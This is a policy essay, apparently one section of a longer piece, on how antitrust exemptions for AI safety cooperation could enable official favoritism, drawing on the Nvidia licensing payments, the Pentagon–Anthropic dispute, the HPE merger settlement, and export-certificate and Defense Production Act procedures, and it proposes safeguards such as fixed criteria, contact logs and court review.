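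The courts may never decide whether such payments are legal, because the companies that pay have little reason to sue. If Nvidia sued and won, the government could still refuse the licenses. Two shareholders did sue Nvidia, but they asked only for company records. An AI developer with a certificate would also have little reason to sue, since challenging an illegal condition would risk its protection.

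A company that depends on such permission also has reason to be careful about what it says. Cameron recounts that before Huang spoke to the lawmakers, White House lawyers emailed his team to ask for "thoughtful consideration" of how disclosures could affect foreign policy or national security. Huang's lawyer said the White House had not told them to withhold anything. The lawmakers present complained that Huang could not recall key details.

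The Nvidia case is stronger evidence that the government used its leverage over a company than that it favored one. The money goes to the government, and Trump announced that "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and others. The government also sought genuine security conditions. In February 2026 it was willing to let ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, buy H200 chips, but Nvidia had not agreed to check its customers, a condition meant to keep the chips from China's military (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026)).

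Nvidia also did not obviously get much for its money at first. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic fell out over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Sam Altman said reflected the same two limits. In the first court rulings, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, finding that they were probably retaliation, but an appeals court in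 Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

If Altman described OpenAI's agreement accurately, the government treated two companies with similar limits very differently. But OpenAI agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes and tied its limits partly to existing law, while Anthropic wanted restrictions of its own in the contract. The Pentagon was also free to choose another supplier, but the designation is harder to justify as ordinary purchasing because it threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

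The government later placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days. Just Security attributes the controls to concern about the models' capabilities and reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government restricted one company by order and the other by request, but the models and circumstances differed, so the unequal treatment is poor evidence of favoritism. Despite the February dispute, Anthropic was among the companies that agreed in the fall to hire auditors under the White House accord.

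The episode suggests that officials may use one power to punish a company for refusing their terms on another matter. Nobody has shown that they would do the same with an antitrust certificate, but a developer in Anthropic's position would have had more to lose if the government could also have revoked its protection from treble damages.

### Certification, affirmative defense or no exemption

Congress could avoid some of this by choosing a different design.

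| | Certification | Affirmative defense with notice | No exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies need before they act | An official's approval | A notice to the government | Nothing, but they act at their own risk |
| How an official can hurt a disfavored company | Refuse, delay, add conditions or revoke | Sue to stop the agreement | Sue over the agreement |
| Who can leave out a competitor | The applicants or the official | The companies | The companies |
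| Protection from private lawsuits | Strong | Partial, since the company must prove its defense | None |

In the hypothetical case, certification lets an official withhold the full $600 million. Suppose instead that Congress gives the developer an affirmative defense that cuts its chance of losing from 10 to 4 percent. The defense is worth $360 million, and no official can withhold it. An official could still threaten to sue. If a government lawsuit raised the chance of losing damages from 4 to 7 percent, the threat would be worth $180 million. The percentages are invented, but they show how a weaker form of protection can also leave the official with much less to trade.

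In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, published antitrust experts' anonymous views on an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed one but thought guidance from the agencies would help, and some recommended business review letters. One expert called guidance "a step removed from direct politicization", while another wished they had more confidence in today's agencies.

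An official who writes business review letters can favor one company by answering it in weeks while keeping another waiting for a year. But a letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, so it is worth much less to a company than a certificate.

S. 5105, the Schiff–Banks bill in the U.S. Senate, uses an affirmative defense with notice. Because companies need no approval, an official cannot hold up a joint delay by doing nothing, or attach conditions to a certificate. The bill also sets no date by which a joint delay must end or be renewed. This removes another chance to bargain, but companies could continue a delay long after the danger had passed unless someone sued.

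Officials would keep some leverage. The notices go to the head of the Antitrust Division, the office at the center of the HPE dispute. Stanley Woodward, who had settled that case, was still running the division in late September. The Attorney General could also sue to stop a joint delay. If he convinced a court that the companies had acted in bad faith, private plaintiffs could use the judgment in their own cases.

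A cautious developer would therefore probably ask about his intentions before it started. The bill has no procedure for such a conversation, so officials would not have to record their answer or give the same one to everyone. Because the notices stay secret, outsiders could not easily tell whether the Department had sued over one delay and ignored a similar one. The bill's limits on the use of notices would at least make it harder for officials to use one openly against a company, for example in a merger review.

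Just Security argues that the bill's safeguards make it "highly unlikely" that companies could abuse the exemption for anticompetitive ends. Those safeguards mainly target companies that use safety as a pretext, and would do little to stop an official from enforcing the law selectively. The bill also lets companies choose their partners, so the leading developers could shut out a smaller competitor without any official's help, as long as their agreement was not an illegal boycott.

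### Whether officials would use the power this way

The administration has opposed an exemption, which is one reason to doubt the danger. It called the companies' request "moat-digging", Law360 reported, and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Officials who wanted to trade exemptions for favors would presumably welcome the power to grant them. No one has produced evidence that an official has offered AI companies such a trade.

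The administration's opposition is good evidence against the claim that it plans to trade exemptions, but little can be inferred from it about how officials would behave if Congress gave them the power. A later administration would inherit that power, and an official's opposition can become a bargaining position, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip. The opposition is also only partial, since in April 2026 the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

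A stronger objection is that prosecutors already have leverage over companies that lack protection, because they can threaten to sue. If a government lawsuit would double the hypothetical developer's chance of losing from 10 to 20 percent, it would add $600 million to the developer's expected losses, as much as the exemption was worth. A clear rule would reduce this leverage.

The objection is right about an affirmative defense, which would help a developer against the government as well as private plaintiffs, but it is less persuasive about certification. A prosecutor who wants to punish a company has to bring a case and persuade a judge, while an official who controls certificates only has to leave an application unanswered. A company can avoid prosecution by staying out of the agreement, but that is bad for everyone else if the agreement is needed for safety.

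A safety emergency may still justify some discretion. Legislators cannot foresee every danger, and an official with access to classified information might realize before the companies do that their joint delay is making matters worse. This is a good reason to let the government stop a harmful agreement quickly, but a much weaker reason to make companies wait for permission, since even an honest official might take too long to approve a useful agreement in an emergency.

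## Safeguards against favoritism

Congress has written two certification laws with stricter procedures than the newspaper exemption. Exporters can obtain antitrust certificates under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982, and companies that cooperate on national defense can obtain protection under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Together, the two laws contain most of the safeguards an AI safety exemption would need.

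### Export certificates

A group of companies that wants to cooperate on sales abroad can apply to the Commerce Department for a certificate. Within ten days the department must publish a notice that names every applicant and describes the plan. It must also send the file to the Attorney General within seven days, including any information it has on the applicants' market share. Commerce can issue the certificate only if the Attorney General agrees. It has 90 days to decide, and it may not issue the certificate in the first 30 days after the notice.

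Under the U.S. Code, applicants must show that their plan will not substantially reduce competition in the United States or substantially restrain a competitor's exports. They must also show that it will not unreasonably affect American prices, treat competing exporters unfairly, or bring the exported goods back for sale at home. If they do, the certificate "shall be issued". Commerce must give reasons for a refusal and reconsider it on request.

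The certificate blocks ordinary antitrust suits and prosecutions over the conduct it describes. People injured by that conduct can still sue if it violates the statute's standards, but they can win only an injunction and actual damages, not treble damages. The judge presumes that certified conduct is lawful, and plaintiffs who lose must pay the company's legal costs. Under the U.S. Code, "any person aggrieved" by a grant or refusal has 30 days to ask a court to set it aside as "erroneous". On its face, that test is easier for challengers to meet than the "arbitrary and capricious" standard that protected Edwin Meese's decision in Detroit.

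Commerce has issued at most a few hundred certificates in more than forty years, and none seems to have led to a scandal over favoritism. The lack of scandal is weak evidence that the checks work, because few companies stand to gain enough from a certificate to be worth an official's attention.

### Defense agreements

Under section 708, the government must start the process. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense. The official ordinarily needs the Attorney General's approval before consulting the industry. Companies and officials then draft the agreement at meetings attended by the Attorney General and the FTC chair, or their delegates. The government must announce each meeting a week in advance and keep a verbatim transcript. Outsiders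 may attend unless the subject is confidential.

Before the agreement takes effect, the official in charge must certify in writing that it is necessary and send a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must also publish a finding that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The participants must be "reasonably representative" of their industry, and a federal employee must attend their meetings. The agreement expires after five years unless the officials renew their findings.

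Even then, the companies get only an affirmative defense. They must prove that they followed the agreement, and the defense fails if the government did not actively supervise the agreement. Until 1975 the President could immunize almost anything he asked companies to do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020).

Officials have made only a handful of well-known agreements under section 708. The FTC gives the example of shipping companies that agree to make vessels available in a military emergency. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the section to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The process was quick given its many steps, but slow for a pandemic. President Trump authorized such agreements on March 27, FEMA published a draft on May 19, and the agreement took effect in August.

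These agreements are also a poor test of whether the checks prevent favoritism, because the government wanted the companies' help and had little reason to make them bargain for protection. The statute also lets the official skip the early consultation with the Attorney General and the FTC if the President personally decides that an agreement is needed after damage to critical infrastructure.

A president could probably use section 708 of the Defense Production Act for AI safety today. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act defines national defense broadly, so an agreement to share warnings about attacks on AI systems might qualify. A joint slowdown would be harder to fit under that definition, and either agreement would need the president's support. Section 708 is permanent, unlike most of the Act's other powers, which lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, according to Taxpayers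 for Common Sense.

### Fixed eligibility and relevant conditions

The most useful part of the export statute is probably its requirement that approval "shall be issued" to every applicant that meets the standards, which leaves officials much less to bargain with. An AI statute could similarly list the tests a developer must pass, such as an outside security audit, and let every competitor that passes join on the same terms. When HPE appealed to the Justice Department's leaders, it raised national security and the danger of an activist investor. Neither argument would have helped under fixed criteria unless Congress had listed it among them.

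Lobbyists would then try to shape the criteria. Congress could, for instance, set a threshold for computing power that only three companies meet, though at least it would have to do so in a public law. A vague criterion such as "trusted developer" would return the choice to officials. Open membership also creates a security risk, because a warning about an unrepaired weakness becomes more dangerous with every company that receives it.

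The law should also limit what officials can ask for. The export statute allows only conditions that help ensure compliance with its standards. A similar rule would have excluded HPE's "Invest in America" plan, which Judge Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found had no connection to the market for wireless networks. William Rinner promised in his June 2025 speech not to use the threat of enforcement for policy goals "clearly beyond the law", but his promise did not bind his superiors.

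A company could still make its promise outside the official document. *Comments of Former Professional Employees of the Antitrust Division* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that HPE had agreed to create American jobs. According to the Journal, the Justice Department left the promise out of the decree because it was unsure it could legally include one. HPE denied making the promise, and the states' later investigation found no side deal. The law could require both sides to certify that no such promises exist and cancel the exemption if the certification is false, much as the export statute voids a certificate obtained by fraud.

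This safeguard would take almost no time, but it would sometimes block a useful condition, since a new American data center might please a politician and also protect a developer's models from spies.

### Contacts, recommendations and reasons

HPE's official list of contacts did not show who attended which meeting and revealed almost nothing about what they discussed, as the former Antitrust Division employees complained. A proper log would give the date, participants and subject of every meeting, call and message.

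It would also drop the Tunney Act's exception for lawyers. Jennifer Mellott emailed HPE's investment promises to the Department. Under the exception, HPE did not have to report the email if she was counsel of record and sent it only to the Department.

Officials should keep their own log of contacts with companies. HPE's disclosure omitted its approaches to the CIA and the Defense Department, and the public had no government list to compare it with. Friends could still talk over dinner or on a private messaging app, but two logs would make hidden contacts easier to discover. Companies should also face a penalty for omissions, such as losing the certificate, since HPE faced none. These rules would make negotiations somewhat less candid. To protect security, the government could publish names and dates promptly and withhold technical details until the company has fixed the weakness.

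The Detroit newspaper case shows why staff recommendations should be public too. Because the administrative law judge's advice was public, Meese had to explain in writing why he rejected it. In the HPE case, the Department kept its staff's advice secret and based its public explanation on HPE's own draft. None of the career staff who had investigated the merger signed the explanation. Publishing their advice would have revealed that the Division had rejected nearly the same terms. It would also have settled whether the staff had opposed suing HPE, which might have helped the company.

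Staff may soften their advice or give it orally if they know the public will read it, and leaders can assign the work to someone more agreeable. Published doubts may also help the government's opponents in court. The export statute partly deals with this by barring plaintiffs from using a refusal, or the reasons for it, as evidence in an antitrust case.

### A second agency and a deadline

If two agencies must approve an exemption, a lobbyist has to persuade both. But the same rule makes it easier to punish a company, because either agency can refuse. It also adds delay and gives more people access to confidential information.

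A second agency would have helped in the HPE case only if it cared about competition and had not already taken HPE's side. HPE had lobbied the CIA, whose director reportedly supported the company. The FTC would be a more natural second agency for AI safety agreements, but Section 708 requires the Attorney General only to consult the FTC chair and does not give the chair a veto.

Deadlines keep officials from stalling until an applicant offers something, provided the law specifies what happens when officials miss a deadline. The export statute allows lawsuits over grants, refusals and revocations but bars court review of officials' other actions, so an applicant might have no remedy if officials don't respond. Automatic approval would solve this problem but let an official favor a friend by doing nothing. It would be better to let the applicant go to a judge when the deadline passes.

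In the HPE case, a minimum waiting period would have been more useful than a deadline. Stanley Woodward settled within about two days of taking over the negotiations. A 30-day wait after public notice, as in the export statute, would have given the Division's staff and HPE's competitors time to object. An AI developer under attack can't wait that long, so Congress could allow a provisional exemption that lapses after a few weeks unless officials complete the full process.

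### Judges and states

A judge can do more about a bad certificate than about a bad settlement. Judge Pitts approved the HPE settlement largely because the Department might otherwise have dropped the case. A judge reviewing a certificate has no similar reason to uphold it, because setting it aside ends the companies' exemption and subjects their agreement to ordinary antitrust law.

However, someone has to be able to bring the case. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, so a general objection to favoritism is not enough. Congress should explicitly authorize suits by states and by competitors that an agreement harms or leaves out. It should also let them question lobbyists and officials under oath, since the states needed almost three months of such work to reconstruct the HPE negotiations.

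The government could still withhold internal emails as privileged, and a competitor might sue just to cause delay. Section 708 offers a way to protect secrets by letting a judge inspect disputed records in private and requiring officials to justify withholding them. But it provides for lawsuits only over access to records, not over the approval itself.

States could also keep the right to challenge the agreement. Section 708 gives companies a defense against state antitrust claims but probably not against claims under state consumer-protection laws. The Congressional Research Service noted that this gap might discourage companies from cooperating. AI developers would worry about it too, since consumers have already sued four of them over an alleged slowdown.

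Under a compromise, states could ask a judge to stop an exempted agreement but could not collect damages for what the companies did while relying on the exemption. A state could then undo a favor without ruining a company that had acted in good faith. States kept the right to challenge the HPE merger, but none appears to have done so, which suggests that they would seldom use this power.

Roger Alford asked in his August 2025 speech whether states must now join every federal antitrust case "as a check on influence peddling". Joining every case would be very expensive, and state attorneys general have political interests too, as the Paramount talks suggested.

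### Expiry dates and officials who object

An expiry date would have done little in the HPE case because the merger is practically permanent, even though the decree lasts ten years. Expiry makes more sense for an exemption that lets companies jointly delay AI models, because the danger may pass. Each renewal gives officials another chance to bargain, so they should have to apply the same fixed criteria as the first time, and the exemption should stay in force until they decide.

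The power to end an exemption early is more dangerous. Under section 708, the Attorney General or the official in charge can end an agreement at any time by written order, and the companies lose protection for anything they do afterwards. The export statute requires written reasons and at least 30 days' notice. In an emergency, the Attorney General can instead ask a judge to stop conduct that threatens "clear and irreparable harm to the national interest". The export statute is a better model for AI because it lets the government act quickly without letting it end the exemption immediately by its own order.

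Officials who object to a decision also need protection. The law could allow anyone who worked on a case to file a written objection, require the agency to publish it with the decision, and forbid retaliation. Such a rule would have put Alford's and Rinner's objections on the record before their dismissal. It might not have saved their jobs, since a court would struggle to distinguish dissent from the insubordination the Department alleged.

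Leaders can also prevent objections by excluding staff from negotiations. The Division's staff appear to have taken no part in the HPE negotiations after June 10, so the law should require one of them to attend every meeting with an applicant. This would give dissenters leverage over elected leaders, and some would use it to obstruct a lawful policy. Officials can also threaten to resign, and the prospect of a resignation helped persuade Nixon to withdraw his ITT order.

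### The President's power to remove officials

Most of these safeguards depend on officials the President can dismiss. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot require the President to have good cause to remove FTC commissioners. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

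The ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, as the law firm Sidley Austin explains in *The End of the Independent Agency*. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that some offices Congress creates, such as the courts and the Federal Reserve, do not have such power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A board that granted antitrust exemptions would almost certainly exercise executive power, so Congress probably could not protect its members from dismissal.

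The President could always remove the Attorney General and the Secretary of Commerce, and he can now also replace an FTC commissioner who refuses to approve a favored company's agreement. This greatly weakens the case for requiring a second agency's approval.

But the replacement would still have to follow the statute. If the law requires a published finding, the new official must write one and defend it in court. Dismissing the previous official would also attract attention, as Nixon's advisers understood. Procedural rules make a favor slower and more visible even when the President controls everyone who applies them. They are most reliable when judges and state attorneys general can enforce them, because the President cannot remove either.

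### Proposals to strengthen the Tunney Act

In March 2026, Senator Amy Klobuchar and eight other Democrats introduced the *Antitrust Accountability and Transparency Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to strengthen the Tunney Act. Representative Jamie Raskin led the House version. The bill would extend the Tunney Act to the FTC and require the government to disclose settlement offers and any promises outside the decree. Judges would no longer have to defer to the government's predictions about a remedy. They could also order evidence about payments, donations or policy changes that a company had offered to officials.

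Merging companies would have to keep their businesses separate until 15 days after the government answered public comments. With 45 days for comments and 30 for the answer, the wait would be about 90 days, whereas HPE closed its purchase within a week.

The most important change would require the government to give 45 days' notice before dismissing an antitrust suit, during which any state attorney general could ask to take over. The judge would have to grant the request unless the parties showed by clear and convincing evidence that the case was hopeless. This would have changed Pitts's reasoning, because rejecting the HPE settlement would have risked an unconditional merger only if every state declined to continue the case.

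The bill has a gap, however, because it covers a "motion" to dismiss, and the rule that worried Pitts lets the parties end a case by signing a joint statement instead. A judge might read the bill broadly, but the sponsors should not rely on that.

*Legislation is supported by antitrust enforcers from both sides of the aisle*, the sponsors' summary from Senator Amy Klobuchar's office, also overstates what the bill would do. It describes disclosure of all communications about a settlement, but the bill keeps the exception for counsel of record. It says that states could intervene as a matter of right, but they could do so only if they had requested an evidentiary hearing in writing and the judge decided to hold one.

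Alford endorsed the bill, as did Jonathan Kanter and Bill Baer, who led the Division under Democratic presidents, and William Kovacic, a Republican former chair of the FTC. Darren Bush, an antitrust scholar who also supports it, said that "true reform is needed" to clarify judges' responsibility for filed cases, according to the University of Houston Law Center.

The American Action Forum, a center-right research group, was more wary in *Updating the Tunney Act Proposal Comes With Risks*. One risk is that companies will have less reason to settle if a settlement brings months of delay and a demanding review. The government might then lose some cases in which a settlement could have provided a useful remedy.

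In April, Senators Cory Booker and Elizabeth Warren proposed a much more drastic measure, the CLEAN Mergers Act. It would break up mergers worth more than $10 billion completed during Trump's second term, unless there was proof that they had not harmed competition (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office's *Warren, Booker, Senate Democrats Introduce Bill to Undo Trump's Corrupt Merger Approvals* (2026)). The bill would presumably cover HPE's purchase of Juniper. The threat of a later breakup might make political favors less valuable, but the bill selects mergers by size and date, so it would also burden companies that never sought a favor.

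Neither bill appears to have passed, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts first. The new Democratic majorities could reintroduce them, but Trump could veto them.

Even the Klobuchar bill would not cover every decision in this history. If officials clear a merger without suing, a state has no case to take over. The bill probably would not have covered Nixon's order to drop the Grinnell appeal either, since the trial court had already ruled. It also does not apply to antitrust exemptions, so Congress would have to write similar rules into any law that created one for AI.

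### Managing without an exemption

Congress could also grant no exemption and leave developers to rely on existing law, as most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted would prefer.

Business review letters are the nearest substitute for a certificate, but they are discretionary too, and a company that gets no answer has little recourse. One of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" responses. The Department could adopt several of the safeguards for these letters without Congress, including a deadline, a public log of contacts and written reasons, but the next administration could drop them just as easily.

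Another expert suggested a standard-setting organization. Developers and outside specialists would write common safety tests, and each company would decide whether to use them. No official would have to approve the arrangement, so officials would have no approval to trade for favors. The large developers might still write standards that smaller ones could not afford to meet. One contributor warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

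Regulation, which one of the experts preferred, also leaves room for favoritism, because regulators choose whom to inspect and can grant waivers. The tariff exemptions suggest that waivers can favor an administration's supporters. If Congress lets an AI regulator excuse individual companies from a safety rule, it should require fixed criteria, a log of contacts and court review for those waivers as well.
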